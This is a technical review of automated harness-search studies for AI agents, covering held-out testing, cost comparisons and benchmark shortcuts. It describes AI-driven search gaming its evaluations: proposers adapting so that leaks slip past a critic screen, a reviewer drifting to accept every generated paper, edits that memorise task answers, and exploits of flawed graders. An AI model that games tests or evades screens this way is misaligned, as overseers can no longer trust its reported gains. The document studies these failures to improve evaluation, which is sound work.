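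A screen's catch rate may fall during a search, below what was measured beforehand. Sol wrote the planted edits without feedback about which ones the auditors would catch. In a search, the same screen checks the proposer's edits for dozens of rounds, and those edits may drift towards whatever it lets through.

Iacob and colleagues observed an extreme case in a search for agents that write scientific papers. A model reviewer accepted or rejected each paper, and in one version of the search the reviewer never changed. By the end, it no longer distinguished between the writer's papers and accepted all 75 produced for validation, although the human-written papers in the dataset had an acceptance rate of about 50%. The reviewer still agreed with the known decisions on 78% of human papers.

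A screen probably exerts less selection pressure than that. In the paper search, the reviewer's approval was the score, so the loop selected for it directly. A critic in a harness search only decides which candidates the loop can score. The papers may also have improved, which would justify some of the extra acceptances.

Even so, the proposer in a harness search can adapt to the screen. It can learn from the rejection reasons that HarnessEvolve returns, or from RRSI's edit history, which contains only candidates that got past the critic. Any leak in that history is one the critic missed, and it is recorded with a large gain. For example, a critic might always recognise four kinds of leak and never recognise a fifth. If the proposer produces all five equally often, the catch rate starts at 80%. Once a leak of the fifth kind has succeeded, the proposer has an example to imitate, and the critic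 will miss every imitation. None of the studies discussed here has measured whether proposers do this.

A test late in the run needs new planted edits, written by a model that has read the search's history up to that point. If the critic catches fewer of these than of the originals, the model has learned from the history how to get past it. Repeating the original test wouldn't reveal this, because the critic hasn't changed and will catch the same edits in round 20 as in round 1.

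Developers could also run a second critic, which should be a different model with access to the search tasks, and record its verdicts without using them in the search. Proposals then can't adapt to it directly. If it flags a growing share of the edits that the first critic passes, the first critic is probably losing its effect. Like a set of held-out tasks, the second critic would lose its value if its results influenced the search.

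The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its reviewers during the search. In the paper experiments, a reviewer evolved by a comparison method had accepted machine-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of machine-written ones. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced.

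Adapting this method to harness edits would require collecting only the edits that a later audit has confirmed as leaks. Most edits that a critic passes are probably legitimate, and rewarding the next critic for rejecting them all would teach it to reject good work.

Replacing the critic also doesn't remove bad edits that the old one accepted. When the Red Queen system replaces a reviewer, it deletes the scores that depended on the old one and recalculates them as the search needs them. A loop with a replaceable critic would similarly have to rescreen the earlier edits in the incumbent program and in any archived version the loop might still use as a parent. For a run the size of RRSI's coding search, that means rereading at most 37 diffs.

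## Measuring gains on unseen tasks and at equal cost

Even with a good screen, developers have to find out whether the final program is better than the one they started with. They can't use the search score for this, because the loop selected the program for its high score.

The simplest check is to run both programs on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, where stored answers and lucky scores from the search give no advantage. A different benchmark is a harder test, because it also removes advantages that depend on the first benchmark's format, tools or grader. A program can fail that test and still be better at the kind of work in the first benchmark, which may be all its developers wanted.

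It also matters what the same effort would have achieved without a search. RRSI's coding run scored about 37 candidates with 178 attempts each, or roughly 6,600 attempts in total, which is 74 for every task in the benchmark. A developer could instead let the starting program try each task several times and keep the best attempt. Which approach uses fewer attempts depends on how many tasks the new harness later runs on. Over 10,000 tasks, the search adds only two thirds of an attempt per task, whereas repetition requires extra attempts on every task.

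### Several attempts with the starting harness

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, point out that earlier studies of harness search had left out this cost comparison. They made it on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who audited harness tampering.) The starting harness had a command-line tool and nothing else, and every method could make five attempts per task:

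- *Parallel sampling* makes five independent attempts with the starting harness.
- *Sequential refinement* uses the same harness but shows the agent a summary of its previous attempt.
- *Harness evolution* is an ordinary search loop that changes one shared harness after each round. Here it was the system of Lin and colleagues, without the component that looks up existing harnesses elsewhere.
- *Harness scaling* rewrites the harness separately for each task.

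The table gives percentages of tasks solved, averaged over the three models.

| Method | No unit tests available | Unit tests available | Solved at least once in five attempts, tests available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

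Without the tests, the model had to judge its own attempts. Making five attempts and choosing one added 4.1 points, while harness evolution ended slightly below the starting harness's score. On GPT-5.4, harness evolution lowered the score from 75.3 to 69.7.

With the tests, parallel sampling solved 82.0% of tasks at least once in five tries, compared with 79.0% for harness evolution. Most of that gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, where parallel sampling led by 74.1% to 64.6%. For the two stronger models, the averages were almost equal. Harness evolution's score of 69.7% isn't comparable to the 82.0% because it is a success rate for single attempts. Parallel sampling uses the tests to pick a successful attempt from the five.

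The comparison is still evidence against the search, because a better harness should raise the success rate on a single attempt, and that rate rose by only 2.1 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from making several attempts, which can be done without a search.

Their search ran for only five rounds, with one attempt per task in each. Lin and colleagues, who gained 7.3 points, used ten rounds and at least two attempts per task. But doubling the budget for Claude Opus 4.6 did not help much. With the doubled budget, harness evolution solved 86.5% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, compared with 88.7% for parallel sampling. These budgets do not include writing the edits, and that omission favours the search.

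### Thirty-four unseen tasks

For the held-out test, Wang and colleagues split the 89 tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing among the resulting harnesses (the validation tasks) and 34 for the final measurement.

| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 |

A search with twice the budget, again with Claude Opus 4.6, ended at 63.0.

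The search may have found little improvement in the first place, which would explain this result without the severe overfitting that the paper infers. When the search could use all 89 tasks, it raised the score on those same tasks by only 2.1 points, so there wasn't much gain to lose.

The test was also imprecise. Two runs on 34 tasks make 68 attempts, so a change of 1.2 or 1.4 points amounts to about one attempt. If attempts vary as much as Zeng and colleagues measured on this benchmark, chance could move the average change by about 5 points in either direction. The result makes a transferable gain of 7 points unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a gain of 2 or 3 points.

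The choice of harness was even noisier. With one attempt at each of the ten validation tasks, a harness's score has a standard error of 8 or 9 points, so picking the highest scorer is close to picking at random. The search may have discarded a better version.

The edits from harness evolution added reminders about the remaining budget, shortened long printouts and blocked the agent from finishing while a required file was missing, all of which could help on other tasks. The edits from harness scaling were mostly memorised fixes. One prompt contained the column names of the dataset in a token-counting task, and another specified which version of a compiler's prerequisite to install. The published examples of task-specific edits all come from harness scaling, which was supposed to adapt to a single task, so they don't explain why the shared harness failed to transfer.

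Wang and colleagues also suggest that Terminal-Bench is not very sensitive to the harness. A command line and a short prompt are enough for most tasks that current models can solve, and the remaining failures may be due to the model.

### Games in which the agent should adapt to one task

The same study found a large benefit on long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based visual games whose rules and goals the agent must work out by playing. The score for each level is the human baseline's number of actions divided by the agent's, squared and capped at 1.15. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 0.25.

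Claude Opus 4.8 played the 25 public games with up to 2,000 actions in each. It averaged 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could keep notes while playing, and 77.5 when it could also write its own tools and skills. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2 in the same three setups. Opus improved on most of the games, with its score rising on 19 and falling on four.

In one game, Terra had to compare small symbols and misjudged their size. With notes alone, it used 1,415 actions on trial and error and cleared one of six levels. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and Terra cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

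That tool may be useless in other games, but nobody will use it there. The agent also learned only from the screen and its own progress, information that any player can see and that would be available in a new game. The actions it takes to learn count against its score. By contrast, an agent that uses the hidden tests to adapt to one Terminal-Bench task has information that a user's request would not include.

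The procedure for writing tools during play is what has to generalise here. The 25 public games are an imperfect test of that, because Wang and colleagues built on VISTA, a harness whose developers had already reported perfect scores on all of them with a newer model. Games that nobody had used in developing the method would be a better test.

The budgets were equal in game actions but not in computing. Opus read, wrote or ran parts of its harness about 169 times per game, and none of this counted as an action. A second experiment, on five simulation games from EdgeBench, gave each method 12 hours, so time spent revising the harness counted toward the limit. The gain was smaller, with the average best score rising from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

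### Transfer from legal work to other office work

Xia and colleagues compared RRSI with four earlier methods on other benchmarks. One of the four, HarnessX, assembles a harness from interchangeable parts. All five searches started from the same harness and used the same 120 legal tasks. They then ran the final harnesses unchanged on JobBench (professional workflows), GDPval (files judged against a human expert's) and APEX-Agents (tasks in simulated offices with mail, calendars and documents).

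| Harness | Legal search tasks | JobBench | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Average of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 36.0 | 48.8 | 34.2 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 37.1 | 49.1 | 35.7 | 40.6 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 90.7 | 37.2 | 47.2 | 33.1 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 35.2 | 47.0 | 31.7 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 36.3 | 48.5 | 34.3 | 39.7 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 40.7 | 52.3 | 37.9 | 43.6 |

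Every method gained on the search tasks, and all scored between 88.5 and 89.2 on the 40 held-out legal tasks, up from 86.9. Only RRSI gained clearly on the other three benchmarks, and it had gained the least on the search tasks. Its small gain on the search tasks is not very informative by itself, because the starting harness already met 89.4% of the legal criteria and had much more room to improve elsewhere.

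Xia and colleagues reran their searches from scratch in all three domains to check whether the result depended on a lucky run.

| Test of RRSI's harness | Starting harness | First search | Second search | First gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out legal tasks | 86.9 | 89.2 | 88.8 | 2.3 (0.9 to 3.8) |
| JobBench | 36.0 | 40.7 | 41.3 | 4.7 (2.9 to 7.4) |
| GDPval | 48.8 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 3.5 (1.8 to 6.9) |
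| APEX-Agents | 34.2 | 37.9 | 38.2 | 3.7 (1.4 to 7.5) |
| SWE-bench Verified (after a coding search) | 82.0 | 83.8 | 83.4 | 1.8 (1.1 to 4.0) |
| Frontier-Eng (after an engineering search) | 17.7 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 4.3 (1.1 to 12.1) |

The agreement between the two searches is the best evidence that the gains are real. The paper reports no second run for the four earlier methods, so the ranking among those is less certain. The abstract gives 4.3 points as the largest gain on a different benchmark, but the paper's results show 4.7 on JobBench.

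The intervals are harder to interpret. Xia and colleagues resampled the tasks 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the resulting differences. This method normally gives an interval roughly centred on the measured gain, but most of theirs extend much further above it than below. On SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 1.8 points is nine tasks out of 500. If nine tasks had changed from fail to pass and none from pass to fail, with one attempt per task, the method would give an interval of about 0.8 to 3.0. More attempts per task would narrow that interval but would not shift it up to the reported 1.1 to 4.0. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the lower limits may be too high.

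The 4.3-point gain on Frontier-Eng, which asks for engineering designs and scores them in simulators, amounts to only about two additional gold medals across 47 tasks. The researchers also had to exclude a section of the benchmark that reused tasks from the search set. Benchmarks with different names can share tasks, so anyone who runs a transfer test should check for overlap first.

RRSI's harness also used 55% more tokens than the starting harness on the legal search tasks, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that evolved harnesses owe part of their gain to extra computing. They did not give the starting harness the same number of tokens, for example by letting it attempt some tasks twice and choose between the results. The four earlier methods used even more tokens than RRSI, so extra computing alone can't explain RRSI's lead over them, but it could explain part of RRSI's gain over the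 starting harness.

### Studies that report larger gains

Lin and colleagues present their results with other models as evidence that Agentic Harness Engineering finds general improvements. They evolved a harness with GPT-5.4, then ran it unchanged with models from three other families. Scores rose from 51.7% to 61.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 56.2% to 62.5% for Qwen 3.6 Plus, and from 36.5% to 41.6% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

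But all of these scores are on the 89 tasks that had guided the search. The test shows that the harness doesn't depend on GPT-5.4, but it doesn't show that the harness works on other tasks. If the harness stored answers to five tasks, any model that would otherwise fail all five would score 5.6 points higher. Stored answers would also help weaker models more, because weaker models fail more tasks. Lin and colleagues did find larger gains for weaker models, although they attribute this to weaker models relying more on the harness to coordinate their work.

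Their test on SWE-bench Verified did use different tasks, and the evolved harness solved two more of the 500 than the starting one. It also used 12% fewer tokens, a useful gain in itself. Two other teams have since tested the same method. It gained nothing on the 34 unseen Terminal-Bench tasks. In the comparison with RRSI, it gained 1.8 points on held-out legal tasks and lost 0.5 on the other office work. The three teams used different models and settings, and none found a large gain on unseen tasks.

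The gains in Evo-Bench are much larger. Huang and colleagues tested harnesses on the 448 held-out tasks from its five benchmarks. The starting harness scored 29.7, and the versions evolved by nine models scored between 35.9 and 46.3. A set of human-built harnesses for these kinds of task scored 47.5.

Most of the improvement came on web research tasks. The starting harness could run commands but had no tool for searching the web, and the models wrote one. The best evolved harness, by GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the score on research tasks from 11.7 to 44.5, which accounts for about four fifths of its total gain. On office tasks, the nine results ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.3. Adding a missing web search tool is a real improvement that carries over to new tasks, but it provides little evidence about whether automated code-improvement search can improve a harness that already has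 the right tools.

The choice of tasks probably also enlarged the gains. Huang and colleagues ran 12 evolved harnesses on 2,329 candidate tasks and kept tasks on which the better harnesses tended to do better. This makes the benchmark more sensitive, but a random sample of tasks from the same five benchmarks would show smaller gains. Four models had produced the 12 harnesses, and the three of them that took part in the final comparison finished first, second and third. They may be the strongest models, or the selection may have favoured tasks that suit the changes they tend to make. Each model had only one run.

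Huang and colleagues also tried two other models as the agent and concluded that evolved harnesses are transferable. But they appear to have run a new search for each model, so the experiment shows that the search works with different models. It doesn't show that a single harness works across them. In one of these runs, Qwen3.7-Max improved a harness for GLM-5.2, raising the overall average from 38.0 to 42.7 even though the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

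Yan and colleagues report the clearest gain on unseen tasks. Their system, Population-Centered Evolution, compares attempts by earlier versions of an agent. On Polyglot, they used 60 tasks for the search and held out 165. Their published averages imply that the starting agent solved 103 of the held-out tasks and the final agent solved 160. This gain was larger than the one on the search tasks, where the success rate rose from 72.3% to 96.0% across five repeated evaluations. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks solved rose from 52.0% to 72.1% across 60 search tasks and 140 held-out ones.

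Gains this large can't be noise, but much of the improvement may come from fixing weaknesses in the starting agent. In one SWE-bench example, 10 of 17 versions submitted an empty patch because the agent could finish without checking that it had written anything. A check for empty patches helps on any repair task. Yan and colleagues' system used fewer tokens in total than the rival search method, but they did not compare it with several attempts by the starting agent. They also tested the final Polyglot harness with seven other models and found an average gain of 25.7 points, but they used only the 60 search tasks.

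Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from differences in the starting harness. In Evo-Bench and in Yan and colleagues' experiments, the starting harness lacked something that almost every task needed, and the search added it. On Terminal-Bench, the agent already had the tool it needed most.

### Crediting individual edits

A harness's total gain doesn't show which of its edits were useful. Xia and colleagues cite *What evolves when we talk about harness evolution?*, an August 2026 post by Ding, Lu and colleagues, for *delta attribution*, which separates edits that add a reusable mechanism from edits that only fit the search tasks. Telling them apart requires measuring each edit's effect on both the search tasks and unseen tasks. Edits that help on both are worth keeping, unlike those that help only on the search tasks.

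Lin and colleagues measured the parts of their harness separately, but only on the search tasks. They added one evolved component at a time to the starting harness, which solved 69.7% of those tasks.

| Harness | Tasks solved | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory only | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware only | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All evolved components | 77.0% | +7.3 |

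The three positive changes add up to 11.1 points, more than the full harness gained. Lin and colleagues found that several components push the agent towards the same final checks, so together they waste steps. Adding components one at a time therefore doesn't divide the total gain fairly. Removing them one at a time from the finished harness can instead understate their value. If two components do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look useless.

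Most of these differences are also too small to distinguish from noise. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and only the effect of memory is at least twice that.

The memory is also the component most likely to contain task-specific content. One of its 12 lessons is about cancelling queued jobs, and Terminal-Bench has a task about cancelling unfinished jobs. The lesson may be sound advice for any program that cancels jobs, or it may mostly help with that one task. Testing on the search tasks can't distinguish between the two. Lin and colleagues conclude that factual content, such as memory, transfers to other tasks and that general advice in the prompt does not. They would need to repeat the component test on SWE-bench Verified to support that.

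Lin and colleagues also checked their proposer's predictions. Of the tasks it predicted an edit would fix, 33.7% changed from fail to pass in the next round, about five times the rate for random guesses. It was much worse at predicting which tasks an edit would break, with only 11.8% of those predictions correct, twice the random rate. This shows that the proposer often correctly identifies why a task failed. But a correct prediction doesn't show that an edit is general, because an edit's effect is easiest to predict when the edit stores the answer to a task.

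### Small test sets and repeated looks

Most of these test sets are too small to detect the gains a search is likely to find. Suppose two programs get different results on 10% of tasks, and the new one wins six in ten of those, for a net gain of 2 percentage points. With one attempt per task, a test needs about 1,950 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the 5% significance level. With 500 tasks, the smallest gain it could detect with the same reliability is about 4 points. With 34 tasks, only three or four results would differ, and even if they all favoured the new program, the difference would not be significant.

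More attempts at each task reduce the noise from the agent, but they don't show how the program would do on other tasks. Using several small benchmarks together can help show this. RRSI's gain appears on all five of the other benchmarks, which makes it more convincing than a gain on only one.

Held-out tasks also lose their value when developers look at them repeatedly. If a developer tested ten equally good harnesses on the 34 tasks, with two attempts at each, and reported the best, the score would be about 5 points too high.

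A set called "held-out" can still be reused in this way. Shah and Kathrotia call their validation set held-out, but its results affect which candidates survive in every round, so the final score has to come from another set. Huang et al. and Wang et al. both kept a separate set for this purpose.

People who design search methods can make the same mistake when they tune the method itself. If they see that a new acceptance rule transfers poorly to the outside benchmarks and adjust the rule in response, those benchmarks have become a search set for the method. Xia and colleagues state that they fixed RRSI's settings without consulting the outside benchmarks. Readers usually have to trust such statements, because papers rarely report how many versions of a method the developers tried.

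### SWE-bench Verified as a transfer test

Lin and colleagues and Xia and colleagues searched on Terminal-Bench and tested for transfer on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) and *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder) describe these findings.

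That makes at least 82 flawed tasks and leaves at most 418 sound ones, or 83.6% of the benchmark. RRSI's final harness scored 83.8%, so it must have passed at least one flawed task. A flawed test may accept one correct solution and reject another, so an agent can pass by happening to write the accepted version or because its model remembers the official fix. At scores this high, a gain of nine tasks may partly reflect a better match with the tests' arbitrary requirements. Xia and colleagues could check this by rescoring both harnesses without the 82 tasks.

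A transfer result can be too low or too high if the model saw the benchmark's fixes in training. If the model remembers a fix well enough to pass with either harness, the task can't distinguish them, so the tiny gain that Lin and colleagues measured is weak evidence that their improvements don't transfer. But an edit that helps the model recall official patches would raise the score on SWE-bench Verified even if the search never used that benchmark, and the gain would disappear on a project the model had not seen.

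A model may have seen tasks in training even if they were held back from the search. This includes the 140 SWE-bench tasks that Yan and colleagues kept aside, though a gain of 20 points across their 200 tasks is too large to dismiss for that reason. A more reliable transfer test for coding would use tasks written after the model's training data ends. Even the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2 doesn't meet that condition, because its tasks come from an existing benchmark of public projects. Terminal-Bench was also repaired, with version 2.1 correcting 28 of its 89 tasks.

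## Shortcuts that held-out tasks share

A shortcut that works across the whole benchmark raises the score on held-out tasks as much as on search tasks, because both sets have the same file layout, formatting and grader.

OfficeQA, for example, has 246 questions about US Treasury Bulletins, which an agent answers from 697 documents converted to text. More than half of the questions mention a scale such as millions, so the agent often has to find a table's unit. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts 66,951 unit statements in these documents and reports that 95.2% of them are followed by a table on the next nonblank line. A proposer could tell the agent to look for units only in the line before a table. This rule would also work on held-out questions, but it would fail on a collection that prints units in column headings.

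Shared grading code can have the same effect. Dan and colleagues had to narrow the grader's test runs on 253 tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro because some runs ended in memory failures or timeouts. A harness edit that happened to avoid such a fault would have raised scores on both search tasks and held-out tasks.

### One rule in place of a whole search

Zeng and colleagues found that shortcuts of this kind explain many of the largest published gains. They examined twelve benchmarks with three models, using text evolved by GEPA, SkillOpt-Lite and similar methods. Most of the benchmarks test question answering, mathematics or spreadsheet work, and none tests software repair.

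Their first test measures how much of a gain a single rule can reproduce:

1. A language model reads the evolved text one instruction at a time and flags any instruction that could explain the gain.
2. The researchers check the flagged instructions by hand and write the likeliest one as a single rule.
3. They add the rule to the starting prompt and change nothing else.
4. They compare the gain from the rule with the gain from the whole evolved text.

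On SpreadsheetBench, the agent fills in cells of a workbook. The grader in the released version reads formulas without recalculating them, so it treats a correct formula as an empty cell. The rule tells the agent to write computed values and never formulas, though many users would prefer formulas because they update when the data change. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the starting agent solved 35.3% of 281 held-out tasks. It solved 75.2% with the rule added, and the evolved agent solved 73.7%. An ordinary held-out test would have confirmed the evolved agent's gain of 38 points.

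Across the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, a single rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The researchers chose each rule after reading the evolved text, so this shows that one rule can recover most of the gain, but not that the rest of the text is useless.

A rule that reproduces a gain may be good advice rather than a shortcut. PUPA tests whether an agent protects private information when it sends requests to an outside model. A rule against copying personal details into those requests reproduced roughly the whole gain, yet Zeng and colleagues found no shortcut in that benchmark. They needed a second test to tell the two apart.

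### Repaired evaluations

For the second test, they repaired the eight benchmarks in which they had found a shortcut. Some repairs restored an official rule that a method's own copy of the benchmark had dropped. Others graded answers by meaning instead of exact wording. The researchers then rescored the same evolved text. These are the percentages for GPT-5.6 Luna on five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Start, released | Evolved, released | Start plus one rule | Start, repaired | Evolved, repaired |
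|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 35.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 69.4 | 75.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.5 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 80.3 | 82.8 |
| OfficeQA | 35.5 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 37.0 | 73.8 | 46.7 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| HotpotQA | 51.2 | 57.9 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 89.2 |

The released grader for AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, accepted only a bare integer. The starting agent could already solve most of the problems but lost credit for how it formatted its answers.

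Across all repaired benchmarks, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Some of the improvement was real, however. Six of the 22 repaired combinations kept gains of more than 5 points, three of them on SpreadsheetBench and three on HotpotQA, where the evolved text had improved how the agent retrieves documents.

Rescoring old text could be unfair to the methods, because their searches used an evaluation that rewarded the shortcut. Zeng and colleagues ran new searches with the repaired evaluation from the start. On OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench, all but one of the new searches gained at most 1.9 points. The exception gained 5.8 points, and its evolved instructions avoided spreadsheet functions that LibreOffice, the program in the repaired grader, does not support. For someone who uses Excel, avoiding those functions is another shortcut created by the repair.

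LiveMathematicianBench was harder to repair. It asks multiple-choice questions about research mathematics, and in some of them one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proven. This option is the right answer whenever it appears. The researchers could leave those questions out when rescoring, but for the new searches they could only balance the option so that it was correct half the time. DeepSeek V4 Flash then gained 5.2 points with GEPA and 3.8 with SkillOpt-Lite. Both gains came entirely from questions that contained the option, because choosing an option that is right half the time is still a good strategy on a hard question.

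LiveMathematicianBench also shows how the one-rule test can miss a shortcut. When GPT-5.6 Luna was given the rule to pick the "stronger result" option, it did so on only 27% of the questions where that option was correct. With the evolved text, it did so on 92%. That text explained why the other options were understated and repeated the instruction just before the final answer. The search had found both the shortcut and a wording that got the model to use it. A gain may therefore depend on a shortcut even if the rule alone recovers little of it.

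### How CHASE looks for unknown shortcuts

CHASE, built by Zhu and colleagues, looks for shortcuts while the search is running. It adds a second coding agent, the *challenger*, which changes how the benchmark presents its tasks. If a harness improves on the released benchmark but loses that gain after a change that should not matter, it probably relied on whatever the challenger changed.

The system divides the tasks into groups that do not overlap. On OfficeQA, the proposer worked with 49 questions and the challenger with another 49. Each of the three rounds had 24 further questions for confirming a result, and 76 stayed sealed until the end. A round has six steps:

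1. The proposer writes three candidate harnesses, and the loop selects one harness from these, the previous harness and the starting harness.
2. The challenger reads that harness and the records of its attempts. It proposes eight changes to the presentation, such as new file names or a different order of fields in a tool's output.
3. Ordinary code runs seven checks on each change. The question, answer, document contents, tools and scoring must stay the same. The change may alter only what it declares, may not depend on a particular question or its answer, and must give the same result each time.
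4. The loop picks two of the changes that pass and runs both the new harness and the starting harness under them. It keeps the change that costs the new harness more of its gain.
5. It repeats this comparison on the 24 fresh questions, since a change chosen for its large effect may owe part of that effect to luck. If the loss is still at least 7.5 points, the change joins an archive of benchmark changes.
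6. In later rounds, a harness qualifies only if it loses no more than 5 points of its gain under each archived change. If no other harness qualifies, the loop returns to the starting harness, which has no gain to lose.

After the last round, CHASE selects the qualifying harness with the highest score on the released benchmark. Unlike HarnessEvolve's leakage gate, CHASE has no rule about the text of an edit, so a reasonable but fragile edit can stay if the proposer finds a sturdier version of it.

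### Measuring the lost gain

A change in presentation may make the tasks harder for every harness, so a lower score alone does not reveal a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues instead compare gains over the starting harness $H_0$. For harness $H$ and change $b$, the lost gain is

$$L_b(H)=\big[S_{\text{rel}}(H)-S_{\text{rel}}(H_0)\big]-\big[S_b(H)-S_b(H_0)\big],$$

where $S_{\text{rel}}$ is the score on the released benchmark and $S_b$ the score on the changed one. If both harnesses drop by the same amount, the lost gain is zero. A negative value means that the gain grew.

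Their coding experiment used the 51-task Hard split of SWE-Bench Pro V2, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The archived change put the issue text between tags and reversed the order of the fields in the output of each command. For the final measurement, each harness made five attempts at each of 21 sealed tasks, or 105 attempts, under each version. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

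| Harness | Passed, released | Passed, changed | Gain, released | Gain, changed | Lost gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 59 | 60 | – | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 68 | 64 | 8.57 | 3.81 | 4.76 |
| CHASE | 71 | 71 | 11.43 | 10.48 | 0.95 |

HarnessEvolve lost more than half of its gain. CHASE passed 71 attempts under both versions, and its gain shrank slightly only because the starting harness passed one more attempt after the change.

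This is weak evidence that CHASE avoids shortcuts better than HarnessEvolve. HarnessEvolve's lost gain amounts to only five attempts. The measure also combines the noise of four scores, so if each score has a standard error of 2 points, the lost gain has a standard error of 4 points. The 95% intervals for the score differences between the two methods include zero. CHASE also had an advantage because its archive contained this change during its search, while HarnessEvolve's search never included it.

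It is even doubtful that the change exposed a shortcut. On the challenger's ten tasks, it increased the harness's gain by 16 points. The loop sent it to confirmation because the only other change it tested had increased the gain by even more, 18 points. On ten confirmation tasks, the same change reduced the gain by 16 points, which put it in the archive. The two results average to zero. CHASE also reused the same confirmation tasks in every round of this experiment instead of drawing fresh ones.

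CHASE's gain over the starting harness is more convincing, with an interval of 1.9 to 22.9 points on the released version. But stronger models have little room for such a gain. Dan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 solves 98.0% of these 51 tasks.

### Results with built-in shortcuts

The strongest results come from Syn-Ledger, a synthetic benchmark into which Zhu and colleagues deliberately built shortcuts. Each of its 320 tasks requires a calculation and supplies twelve ledger documents, two of which contain the necessary amounts. In the released version, those two tend to have short file names, sit in shallow folders, appear early in search results, show the relevant records first and use an ordinary table format. Each of these five features is present in seven eighths of the needed documents. In the neutral version, none of the features helps to identify them.

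| Harness | Released | Neutral | Lost gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 81.89 | 15.22 | – |
| Meta-Harness | 82.05 | 19.87 | −4.49 |
| HarnessCompass | 80.45 | 14.74 | −0.96 |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59 | 18.27 | 8.65 |
| Search scored on the neutral version | 83.01 | 32.69 | −16.35 |
| CHASE | 87.18 | 38.30 | −17.79 |

The scores are percentages on 208 unseen tasks. HarnessEvolve scored highest on the released version but lost most of its gain on the neutral version, where CHASE scored 38.30% and HarnessEvolve scored 18.27%. The 95% interval for that difference is 14.7 to 25.5 points. A developer who had only the released version's held-out tasks would have chosen HarnessEvolve.

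The starting harness fell by 67 points between the two versions, so the model relied heavily on favourable presentation before any search began. The lost gain does not show this, because it subtracts the starting harness's own drop. The neutral version also takes more work, because the needed records are more often in the second half of a file and an agent can read from files only six times, three records at a time. CHASE's harness may have scored well partly because it used those six reads better, which is a real improvement but not the same as avoiding a shortcut.

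CHASE even beat a search that chose its harnesses by their scores on the neutral version. Unlike CHASE, that search also used HarnessCompass's fixed rules against task-specific edits, which may have held it back. CHASE may also have won by luck, since the paper gives only one final harness per method. Zeng and colleagues found that repeated runs of one method can produce harnesses whose true scores have a standard deviation of up to 12 points.

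### Results on financial documents

On OfficeQA, the first harness gained 8.16 points on the proposer's questions. It added a reminder for the agent to keep track of units and loosened the document search. The challenger flagged a possible reliance on the usual position of units and notes, and suggested collecting them in front of each table. CHASE ran a smaller change, which moved the text of each search result, in its original order, into a field with a new name and labelled it as context that belongs before a table. With this change, the gain of 8.16 points became a loss of 5.10. On 24 fresh questions, the change reduced the gain by 14 points.

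The harness was therefore sensitive to the format of search results, but there is no evidence that it relied on the position of units. Its average score did not change further when Zhu and colleagues later moved the units and notes as well. The rule about the line before a table is still an example of a possible shortcut, not one they found.

In the second round, CHASE rejected a candidate that had gained 15.31 points on the released version and 9.18 on the changed one, because the difference of 6.12 exceeded the limit of 5. The harness it finally selected had gained only 4.08 and 0.00 on the same questions. The limit applies only to the gain lost between versions, so it excluded a candidate that had gained more on both. Each score is based on 98 attempts, so 6.12 points is six attempts, and chance may explain the rejection. Selecting harnesses by the smaller of their two gains would have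 favoured the rejected candidate.

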